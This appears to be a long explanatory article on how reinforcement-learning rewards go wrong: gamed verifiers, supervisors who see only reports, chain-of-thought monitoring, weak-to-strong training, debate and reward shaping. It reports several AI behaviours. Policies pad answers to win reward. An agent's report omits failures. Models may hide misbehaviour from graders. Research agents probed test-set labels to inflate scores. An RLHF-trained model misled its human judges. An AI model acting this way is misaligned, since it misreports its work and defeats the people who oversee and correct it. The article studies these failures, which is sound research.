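In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's own score on held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667, because the policy had learned to pad its answers. It did the same with the recall-only verifier, which also ignores irrelevant features, so the padding doesn't depend on one particular formula. The decision-only verifier failed differently because nearly every answer stated the right decision. In 137 of 150 steps, all the rewards in a group were therefore equal and the policy learned nothing.

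Random misreadings did about as much damage as the sufficiency verifier, which complicates the distinction between harmless random errors and harmful systematic ones. Misreading 15% of features is severe, since with ten features about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading. The damage also depends on the optimiser. In an earlier configuration without gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update), the same noise brought the true reward down to 0.083. But random misreadings didn't teach the policy to pad, and the noisy verifiers' scores ended below the true reward, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong, whereas the sufficiency verifier would have shown them a near-perfect score.

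The amount of damage is uncertain. On average, the sufficiency runs ended 0.218 below the runs with the exact verifier. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 and exceeded two standard errors in seven. None of the researchers' explanations accounted for the smaller gaps, and they trained no model above 4 billion parameters. The AI judge's good result comes from a single run.

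Padding did carry over to a new setting, real access-control policies, where the model trained on sufficiency cited nearly every feature. Its precision tied for the lowest of any version, but its F1 score was the highest, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have picked the model that padded.

### Stopping early, penalising drift and refreshing labels

Developers rarely optimise without limit, and the curves measured by Gao and colleagues show that moderate optimisation can help. A developer could keep the gain by stopping when the gold reward peaks, but finding that peak requires some measure of the gold reward, because the proxy score keeps rising past it. Stopping early would also have achieved little in Wen's experiment, where accuracy hardly rose.

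Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution, and the developer learns about these rewards only from M comparisons. M comparisons can mention at most 2M answers, and the best of N random draws exceeds the average by roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations. This limits the gain however cleverly the developer uses the data. A KL budget of K sets a second limit, so the achievable gain grows roughly as

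√(min{ln M, K})

Allowing more drift than about ln M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. More data raises this limit slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues report that the rule fitted their experiments well, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. As in the earlier work, the gold model supplied the labels, so the rule describes errors from having too little data. It does not cover bias in the labels, such as judge B's preference for confident answers, which would persist even with a million comparisons.

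Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. In the Meta and Yale experiment, a KL penalty did not prevent the decline with AI judges that gave no reasoning.

A KL penalty applies to good and bad changes alike. Suppose the policy always gets a question wrong and sounds confident in 20% of its answers. If it changes to sounding confident every time, the KL divergence is ln 5, or about 1.61, so a penalty weight of 0.1 deducts 0.16. The average reward from judge B rises from 0.2 to 1, a gain of 0.8, which far exceeds the deduction. A penalty large enough to prevent this change would equally discourage the policy from moving to a correct answer that it initially gave 20% of the time.

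As the policy changes, the developer collects fresh labels on its latest outputs and retrains the reward model. If each of k rounds follows the same curve, the formula for reinforcement learning implies an improvement of γ × d × ln k in the gold score. With γ = 0.1 and d = 5, four rounds would add 0.69. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

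Refreshing labels works only if the supervisor recognises the new outputs as bad. Judge B would approve new confident wrong answers just as it approved the first ones. Fresh labels might even have made the problem worse in Wen's experiment, because people accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers from the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 46.7% before that training.

### When the supervisor sees only part of what happened

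A careful expert can also reward the wrong behaviour if they cannot see everything the model did. Suppose an AI agent updates a company's customer records and then writes a report, and the supervisor reads only the report. On one run, 50 records fail to update. A report that mentions the failures scores 0.4 and one that omits them scores 1, so training favours omitting them. The supervisor has not misread the report, because one that omits the failures looks exactly like a report of a complete success.

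Marking every clean report down to 0.8 doesn't solve the problem, because it penalises real successes just as much and hiding a failure still scores twice as much as admitting it. Inspecting the records does help. If the supervisor inspects a random share of runs and gives any concealed failure it finds 0, admitting failure has the higher expected reward only when that share exceeds 60%. If the score for concealment is −5 instead, inspecting a little over 10% of runs is enough. The robotic hand that only appeared to grasp its object exploited a similar gap between what the supervisor sees and what happened.

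Some information may be better withheld from supervisors, including the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see it. This is because a grader who marks down incriminating thoughts may teach the model to stop writing them while it goes on misbehaving. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning left out of the reward may reveal things that training discourages a model from showing in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Developers can inspect this reasoning separately.

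OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* explains that when bad behaviour disappears during training, the model may have stopped misbehaving or may only have become better at hiding it. Its outputs alone can't show which. Reading the model's reasoning can help, provided that training hasn't put pressure on the reasoning too.

Practice has not always matched this policy. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some recent models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that this had not made those models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company measures how well it can monitor its models during training as well as before deployment.

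A grader who can't see the model's reasoning may reward a correct answer that the model reached by cheating. A separate monitor can catch some of these cases, but if its findings are used in the reward, they create some of the same pressure to conceal.

### Errors that the reward model adds

A policy's systematic errors can also come from how its reward model generalises, which depends partly on the language model that the reward model was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models keep some of the starting model's biases. The researchers used reward models to score one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama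 scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma tended to rank words about relationships higher. The language models showed the same difference before they were turned into reward models.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models, changing only the starting model. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. In their experiments, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even with that many, a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. A pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on over 630,000 comparisons also still differed strikingly, perhaps because their training method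 was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

These are differences in values rather than factual mistakes, since "Love" and "Freedom" are both reasonable answers. The experiments relied mostly on one-word answers and did not test how far the leanings carry over to policies trained with the reward models. But they show that two reward models trained on identical judgements can still reward different things, so at least some of what a reward model favours doesn't come from its supervisors.

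A developer can look for the source of an error by asking the supervisor to judge suspicious outputs. If the supervisor rejects a wrong answer that the reward model scored highly, the reward model introduced the error, and labels on similar answers should help. If the supervisor approves the answer too, more such labels will only reinforce the mistake. Wen's results point to this second situation, because the people who accepted the wrong answers were judging them directly.

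Another check is to train a second reward model on the same labels from a different starting model. If the two models score an answer differently, the labels alone don't determine its score, and a person should review the answer. Agreement doesn't show that the score is right, because both models may have learned the supervisor's mistake or acquired the same bias from similar pretraining text.

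## Supervisors who know less than the model they train

Supervisors sometimes approve wrong answers because they don't know enough to spot the errors. This becomes more likely as models improve. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could reliably check for safety.

### The argument that competence is a cap

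Call the model in training the *student*. The argument that it can't outgrow its supervisor is short:

1. Training rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor.
2. The supervisor makes mistakes on hard cases.
3. The student therefore learns to make the same mistakes.

A student that learned to agree with its supervisor on every case would be exactly as accurate as she is. If she is right on 60% of yes/no questions and the student on 75%, the student must disagree with her on at least 15% of them, although its training rewarded agreement. Anyone who rejects the argument has to explain either why the student would fail to agree or why the supervisor's verdicts are better than her own abilities suggest.

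A supervisor's verdicts may be better than her own solutions partly because checking can be easier than doing. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can check a completed grid in a minute. If she solves 30% of puzzles but judges 95% of finished grids correctly, her competence as a supervisor is 95%. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when a judge improved a policy that started out as the same model. But training is still limited by what the supervisor can check, and the readers and programmers whom Wen and colleagues tested in 2024 often judged wrong answers to be correct.

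### Weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested the argument by putting a small model in the human's place:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. This is the student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student had closed:

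share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 80, the share is 15/20 = 0.75. A student that matches its supervisor has a share of 0, and a worse one has a negative share.

One student can recover a larger share of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling than another student, yet be less accurate. In one experiment, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised two newer networks. One reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a share of 0.58. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a share of 0.42.

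The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old:

| Task | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, so a supervisor's competence doesn't strictly limit the student's. But the reward model in the last row only slightly outperformed its supervisor. The researchers measured the reward model's accuracy but didn't train a policy on its scores, so these results don't include the effect of a policy exploiting the reward model's remaining errors.

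Some changes to the training helped, but none worked in every setting. One added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median share from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Another had each model teach a slightly larger one, instead of having the smallest teach the largest directly. This helped for chess but not on the preference task.

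### Errors that the student can't copy

A student may disagree with its supervisor because the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern the student can learn. Burns and colleagues tested this by changing the kind of error while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. It hardly improved on a supervisor built so that the student could reproduce its verdicts.

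In a more extreme test, they added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so the student could agree with the supervisor by copying it. The average share recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. The student and the task were the same as before, so the student's advantage had depended on the supervisor's answers being hard to copy.

Theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier proofs that a student can surpass a supervisor whose mistakes it cannot fit, but notes that these proofs often don't guarantee that practical training will achieve this. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a shortage of data can prevent a student from copying its supervisor. In its simplest setting, the supervisor and student are the same kind of linear model,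 and the student sees too few labelled examples to reproduce the supervisor exactly.

If a shortage of data protects the student, training it longer on the same supervisor's labels could remove that protection. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this on the preference task. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping each run at its best point would have raised the share recovered by about 0.05 on the preference task and about 0.15 on the language tasks. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because finding the best point requires correct labels.

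Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. However, the mistakes came from small language models, whose behaviour the students may never have learned to predict. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting people, which may make human mistakes easier to copy.

Li and Cai give an exact account of which errors pass to the student, for a student that is a linear model and measures error by squared distance. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part it can't represent, which it filters out:

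student's error = error it would make with perfect labels + inherited part

Suppose two supervisors each have an error of 5, and the student would have an error of 1 with perfect labels. If the student filters out 4 of the first supervisor's error and inherits 1, it ends with an error of 2. If it filters out 1 of the second supervisor's error and inherits 4, it ends with an error of 5, no better than the supervisor. A developer who picks supervisors by accuracy alone would treat the two as equally good.

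The student can also do worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) examined supervisors that had learned from one kind of data and then labelled another. In 11 of 19 tests with different kinds of image corruption, the student was less accurate than the supervisor.

### What the student already knows

The student may not need the supervisor to teach it the task. A model trained on a lot of code may already distinguish working programs from broken ones, so the labels only have to indicate which distinction the developer wants. Burns and colleagues found some support for this on seven language tasks, where showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning them.

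This knowledge came partly from people, since the models were trained on text by humans who could do the tasks. Knowledge that no human has may be harder to draw out. The image experiment avoids part of this problem because the newer networks had learned from unlabelled pictures, and they still outperformed their supervisor.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker supervisor. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a chat-preference task and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

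Several of the agents' methods relied heavily on information already in the student model. One, which recovered 0.93, looked for a pattern in the student's internal activity that separated better answers from worse ones, and gave more weight to labels that matched this pattern. It also rewarded the student for reversing its output when the two answers were swapped.

The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could score their predictions on the test set as often as they liked. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. The researchers then tested two of the methods on new tasks. The best one worked on both mathematics and code, while the other worked only on mathematics, apparently because the student's own judgements of code were poor. In a third test, on the much larger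 Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

### Choosing labels by consensus

A developer with several weak supervisors can look for the labels most likely to be right. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, did this for biological reasoning, where experts can't check millions of steps. A typical question asks whether suppressing one gene in a certain kind of cell affects the activity of another. The method has four stages:

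1. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model writes 351,000 chains of reasoning.
2. Several labellers mark each step as correct or incorrect, and the majority decides. Some of the labels come from a 32-billion-parameter AI judge. Others come from models that continue the reasoning from that step and count how often they reach the right answer.
3. A program measures how far the labellers agree on the step, and how far they agree on the 20 most similar steps. Each measure is high or low, which gives four groups of steps.
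4. The program selects chains so that the four groups are about equally common, then trains a reward model on them.

The selection therefore keeps many disputed steps as well as agreed ones. To test the reward model, the researchers had a policy write eight answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. Where there are two, they come from different ways of finding similar steps:

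| Test | All 351,000 chains | 100,000 selected chains |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of cell | 64.0 | 64.5 |
| New kind of cell, answers from another policy (RBIO1) | 70.6 | 68.4, 69.7 |
| New task, linking gene variants to disease | 87.4 | 88.9, 89.1 |

The selected chains did about as well as the full set with less than a third of the data, which is useful if training is expensive. The evidence that they produce a *better* reward model is mixed, since the full set did better with RBIO1. This is also not a clean test of the competence argument, because the AI judge was eight times the student's size and the labellers had access to the correct final answer.

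Consensus also can't reveal an error that all the supervisors share. Li and Cai construct two situations in which two supervisors give exactly the same labels but the truth differs. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 higher than that supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. A developer couldn't tell which situation is real from any amount of unlabelled data, but could with some correct labels. In their model, the number of correct labels required doesn't grow with the size of the student. It depends on how uncertain the comparison between supervisors remains given the existing data.

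### Rewards without an outside supervisor

If the model already knows more than its supervisor, a developer might leave the supervisor out. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards based on a model's confidence and on agreement among its answers.

With a *majority-vote reward*, the policy answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Suppose the policy faces 100 yes/no questions. On 70 of them it is right 60% of the time, and on the other 30 it is right 40% of the time, so its average accuracy is 54%. With enough samples, the majority is right on the 70 and wrong on the 30. If training continues until the policy always gives the majority's answer, its average accuracy rises to 70%, but its accuracy on the 30 questions falls from 40% to zero. All the sampled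 answers to each question then agree, so every advantage is zero and the reward can no longer correct the policy's errors.

Training in this example improves the policy, but only enough to make a single answer as good as a vote among the untrained policy's answers. Voting doesn't always help. In the experiments by Chan and colleagues, taking the most common answer instead of a single one raised one policy's score from 53.2 to 55.6 but lowered RBIO1's from 56.6 to 54.6.

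Longer training brings a worse danger, because a policy that answers "yes" to everything also agrees with itself perfectly and earns the full reward. Yang and colleagues warn that when a model and its evaluator develop together, they may adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. A developer couldn't detect this decline from the reward, and so needs some questions with verified answers to decide when to stop training.

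A *confidence reward* is higher when the policy gives higher probability to its own answer. An answer held with 90% confidence gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong. This can raise accuracy if the model's most likely answer is usually correct, as with the random rewards discussed earlier, but it also strengthens confident mistakes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) report in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that studies of a closely related method, which trains models to be less uncertain, concentrated on mathematics and code with particular Qwen models. Those results may not hold for other models, since wrong references on mathematics harmed Qwen far less than Llama.

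### Unsupervised elicitation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues had a pretrained model label a whole dataset so that its labels fit together. Their method scores a set of labels as follows:

score = α × predictability − number of contradictions

Predictability measures how probable the model finds each label after seeing all the others, and α sets its weight. A contradiction might be calling A better than B and also B better than A. The search works like this:

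1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the existing ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
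5. Repeat from step 2, then train the model on the finished labels.

The researchers compared Llama models trained on these labels with Llama models trained on correct or human ones:

| Task | Accuracy with correct or human labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% (correct) | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct) | 90.9% |
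| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct) | 79.7% |

On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. The researchers estimated this from 100 examples, with a margin of error of about 10 points, but the model was still clearly more accurate. This is good evidence against a strict cap, since training on human labels did much worse.

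The result for helpful answers is weaker evidence. Each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority verdict of four people. The model's labels may have done better because individual votes are noisy. People also still defined the right answers used in the test.

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. They fit a reward model to the model's own labels on 5,000 comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes. The assistant matched one trained with human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The researchers scored both trained assistants with another Anthropic reward model, so it is unclear whether people would have found them equally good.

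The labelling process can also collapse. Without the penalty for contradictions, it almost always gave every pair of assistant answers the same label, because identical labels are easy to predict.

The method also fails when the model has no way to know what the developer wants. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model to pick the better poem in each pair. Its labels led to results no better than guessing. A supervisor who knows less than the model about medicine or programming may still be the only one who can tell it what she wants.

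### Helping the supervisor

Developers can also keep the same supervisor and make the task easier. Burns and colleagues note that methods of this kind usually exploit a problem's structure, for example that it can be divided into parts or that checking a solution is easier than producing one.

An AI-written critique points to a possible fault, so the supervisor can check one claim instead of searching the whole answer. Wang and colleagues found that an AI judge became much more accurate when it had a critique to compare with, though humans rather than an AI wrote the critiques in that experiment.

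Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the reverse, using reinforcement learning to train the strong student to write critiques for its weak supervisor. None of the four methods they tuned by hand, including this one, recovered more than 0.23 of the gap on chat preferences. That figure measures the final predictions on test questions, so it doesn't show how much the critiques improved the supervisor's verdicts. People might also benefit more from critiques than this supervisor, which was a very small language model.

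In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and the supervisor decides which answer is right. Each model is meant to expose the other's errors. If one quotes a misleading sentence from a long document, the other can quote the next sentence, and the supervisor only has to read those two.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained a model that misled its human supervisors, who had no opposing argument to read. The experiment measured the supervisors' accuracy only without debate, so it shows the problem that debate is supposed to solve but doesn't test whether debate solves it.

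Adding an opposing debater won't necessarily make a supervisor more accurate. Suppose a supervisor is right 60% of the time alone. In half the debates, the honest side finds a decisive error that she can check, and her accuracy rises to 95%. If her accuracy stays at 60% in the other half, she is right 77.5% of the time overall. But if skilful arguments for wrong answers reduce it to 20% in that half, she is right 57.5% of the time overall, slightly less than with no debate. A test of debate therefore has to include cases where the honest side has no simple proof.

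*Decomposition* splits a task into parts that the supervisor can check separately, as the step-by-step labels in the biological study do. With RBIO1 as the policy, a single answer scored 56.6, and the answer the full reward model chose from eight scored 70.6. A perfect selector would have scored 85.6, so checking the steps recovered about half of the possible improvement. Chan and colleagues measured the quality of the selected answers while leaving the policy unchanged. They didn't measure whether the steps helped human supervisors, or what a policy would learn from the rewards.

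Splitting a task also gives the supervisor more chances to make a mistake. If she judges each step correctly 95% of the time and her mistakes are independent, she judges every step of a ten-step answer correctly about 60% of the time. She can also approve every step and miss a fault in how the steps fit together, such as two functions that each work but expect dates in different formats.

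## Reward shaping and when it leaves the task unchanged

Scoring each step of an answer, instead of only the result, is a form of *reward shaping*. Designers add intermediate rewards so that the policy learns sooner. A robot that earns a reward only for a finished model aeroplane may never finish one by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Shaping replaces the task's own reward R with

R′ = R + F

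where F is the extra reward. The policy then learns whatever earns the most R′, which may not be what earns the most R.

### A bonus that makes circling pay

In a simple example, a corridor has three squares: A, B and the goal. An agent starts at A, moves one square at a time, and receives a reward of 10 on reaching the goal, where the episode ends. The *discount* is 0.9, which means a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. Walking straight to the goal is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the reward comes on the second step.

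To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 each time the agent enters B. Finishing is now worth 3 + 9 = 12. But an agent that walks back and forth between A and B collects the bonus on every other step, which is worth

3 + 3 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.81² + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) = 15.8

The best policy under the shaped reward never reaches the goal. Any bonus above about 2.11 has this effect.

The same thing happened in a bicycle simulation in 1998. Klassen (2016) quotes the researchers' account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The researchers rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and didn't penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

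### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that can't cause this problem. The designer gives each state a number called its *potential*, written Φ, and pays out the changes:

F = discount × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal under R + F is also optimal under R, and vice versa.

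The proof can be done by adding up the shaping rewards along any path. Write γ for the discount and s₀, s₁, s₂ for the states visited. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step, so after n steps the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The first term disappears if the task ends in a state with zero potential, or if the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, because γⁿ then shrinks towards zero. The shaping then adds −Φ(s₀) in total, whatever the agent did. The returns of all policies that start in the same state change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, since a policy 0.5 below the best one is still 0.5 below it after shaping.

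In the corridor, let the potentials of A, B and the goal be 0, 5 and 0:

| Move | Shaping reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| B to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |

Finishing gives a discounted return of 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as without shaping. A loop from A to B and back gives 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. The agent still gets an immediate reward for entering B, but the discounted penalty for leaving B cancels it.

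Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential form is necessary for a guarantee that covers every task. A plain bonus of 2 for entering B does no harm in this corridor, because finishing is worth 11 and circling 10.5. If the reward at the goal were 9 instead of 10, finishing would be worth 10.1, and the same bonus would make circling the better choice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that safe shaping rewards outside the potential form exist once the environment is fixed. A designer who uses one has to know the environment well enough to check that the reward is safe there.

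*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying every reward change that preserves optimal policies. The result also matters for measuring the distance between two rewards, since R and R + F can look very different and still define the same task.

### When an episode ends with potential left over

The cancellation leaves a final term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), which is harmless only if the agent can't influence it. Suppose a trapdoor beside A ends the episode with no reward, but the designer mistakenly gives it a potential of 12. Stepping through it yields 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is more than the 9 for reaching the goal.

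If the episode continued below the trapdoor, the agent would receive a shaping reward of 0.9 × 12 − 12 = −1.2 on every later step. After discounting, these rewards add up to −10.8, which cancels the gain. If the episode ends at the trapdoor, the agent never receives them and keeps the gain. Setting the potential of every end state to zero solves the problem. Time limits need the same care, because when an episode is cut short, the potential of the agent's last state still counts toward its total reward.

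### Why shaping can speed up learning or slow it down

The theorem is about which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds them. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed how the potentials affect learning. His proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total future reward from taking each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

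One learner in the corridor starts with every estimate at 0 and receives the shaping rewards. A second learner receives no shaping rewards but starts with each state's potential added to its estimates for that state, so both moves from B start with an estimate of 5.

- On the first move from A to B, the first learner receives 4.5 and expects nothing more from B. The second receives 0 but expects 5 from B, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 after discounting. Both raise their estimate for that move by the same amount.
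- On the move from B to the goal, the first learner receives 5 where it expected 0, and the second receives 10 where it expected 5. Both estimates rise equally again.

Wiewiora proved that the two learners' updates match if they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if the rule for choosing depends only on the differences between a state's Q-values, as nearly all common rules do. He concluded that a designer whose learner keeps a table of estimates should just set better starting values.

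A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and a bad guess can mislead the agent for a long time. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the starting estimates are too low, the time to find it can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Estimates that are too high keep the growth polynomial, at least where actions have predictable results. An agent with bad potentials may run out of training time before it benefits from the guarantee.

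The ideal potential is each state's *optimal value*, the total reward the best policy would earn from there. In the corridor, that is 9 at A and 10 at B. Moving from A to B then gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, finishing from B gives 10 − 10 = 0, and turning back from B gives 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) proves that under this potential the best actions always get an expected reward of zero and all others get less, so the agent can recognise a mistake immediately.

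Designers approximate the optimal values, because knowing them exactly would mean the task was already solved. Klassen describes an example from the 1999 paper, a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 8 steps away gets −10. Zou and colleagues instead learn a potential from a set of related tasks and apply it to new ones. Robotics researchers have used recorded reference movements. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* mentions a simulated two-legged robot that learned faster this way, though the gain depended strongly on the quality of the references.

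### Potentials for actions, changing potentials and fading bonuses

A potential for states can't express advice about actions, such as "go right at B". Forbes and colleagues credit Wiewiora with extending potentials to pairs of states and actions. Each learned Q-value is then too low by the potential of its state-action pair, so the agent has to add that potential back before choosing an action. At B, finishing is worth 10 and turning back 8.1. If the advice gives finishing a potential of 5 and turning back 0, the learned values are 5 and 8.1, and an agent that didn't add the 5 would turn back, contrary to the advice.

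Potentials can also change over time. They still cancel in the sum as long as the program uses the same number when the agent leaves a state as it did when the agent arrived there. A 2015 method was presented as a way to turn any reward into a potential over states, actions and time, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the method can change the optimal policy.

As a simpler remedy, they proposed multiplying the shaping reward by a factor that falls steadily to zero before training ends. In the corridor, finishing becomes the best policy again once the bonus of 3 has shrunk to about 70% of its original value. The agent then needs enough training time left to unlearn circling.

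Another method, designed for exploration bonuses, deducts all of the agent's bonuses at the last step of the episode. This requires episodes that end, since an agent that circles forever would keep its bonuses.

Forbes and colleagues tested such methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent hardly ever scores without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. None of the earlier methods did better than the plain exploration bonus, which isn't guaranteed to leave the task unchanged. Their own method changes a bonus only when it would make a worse action look better or a better one look worse, and they report that it beat the plain bonus. Its guarantee is exact only when the method uses the true values of the agent's actions, but in practice it uses the agent's own estimates, which are poor early in training.

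### Human feedback as shaping

People can supply F by reacting to an agent's actions. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a person signals approval or disapproval as the agent acts. The agent learns to predict these signals and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up approval over future steps, because the method assumes that the person has already considered an action's later consequences.

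That assumption prevents circling for approval, but it requires the trainer to do all the looking ahead. If a designer instead adds the predicted approval to the task's reward, the circling problem returns. A trainer who gives 3 points for each entry to B would have to subtract 3.33 for each return to A to make the loop worthless. Few people would track points that precisely while watching a robot.

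If the trainer rates how promising the situation is, rather than how good the last move was, a program can use her ratings as potentials and calculate the rewards itself. The robot progress labels that Cao and colleagues collected would suit this purpose. Without discounting, a robot that drops a screw and then recovers regains only the reward it lost, so it can't gain by dropping screws on purpose.

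### Rewards for reasoning steps

Language models that solve problems in several steps face the same shortage of rewards, because a check on the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong. A *process reward model* scores each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these models as a direct application of potential-based shaping and says the theorem makes them a principled choice.

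This is true only if the program rewards *changes* in the score. Suppose the score is 0.9 at every step. If the program gives the score itself as the reward, the total is 9 points after ten steps and 18 after twenty. If it rewards changes, without discounting, a step that leaves the score at 0.9 adds nothing.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found out what happens when the scores are paid directly. They trained Qwen2 1.5B, a small language model, with PPO and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems:

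| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct final answer | 30.6% |
| The same, plus a learned score for the whole answer | 30.6% |
| Correct final answer, plus a score for each step | 11.2% |
| The same, with step scores clipped | 30.3% |
| The same, with differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| The same, with both changes | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is from the first of five passes through the data, and accuracy fell later. The policy had learned to pad its answers with empty steps. One such step, "Step nothing", scored 0.13. A correct answer was worth 5 points, so 39 of these steps earned more than solving the problem. One response scored about 146 points.

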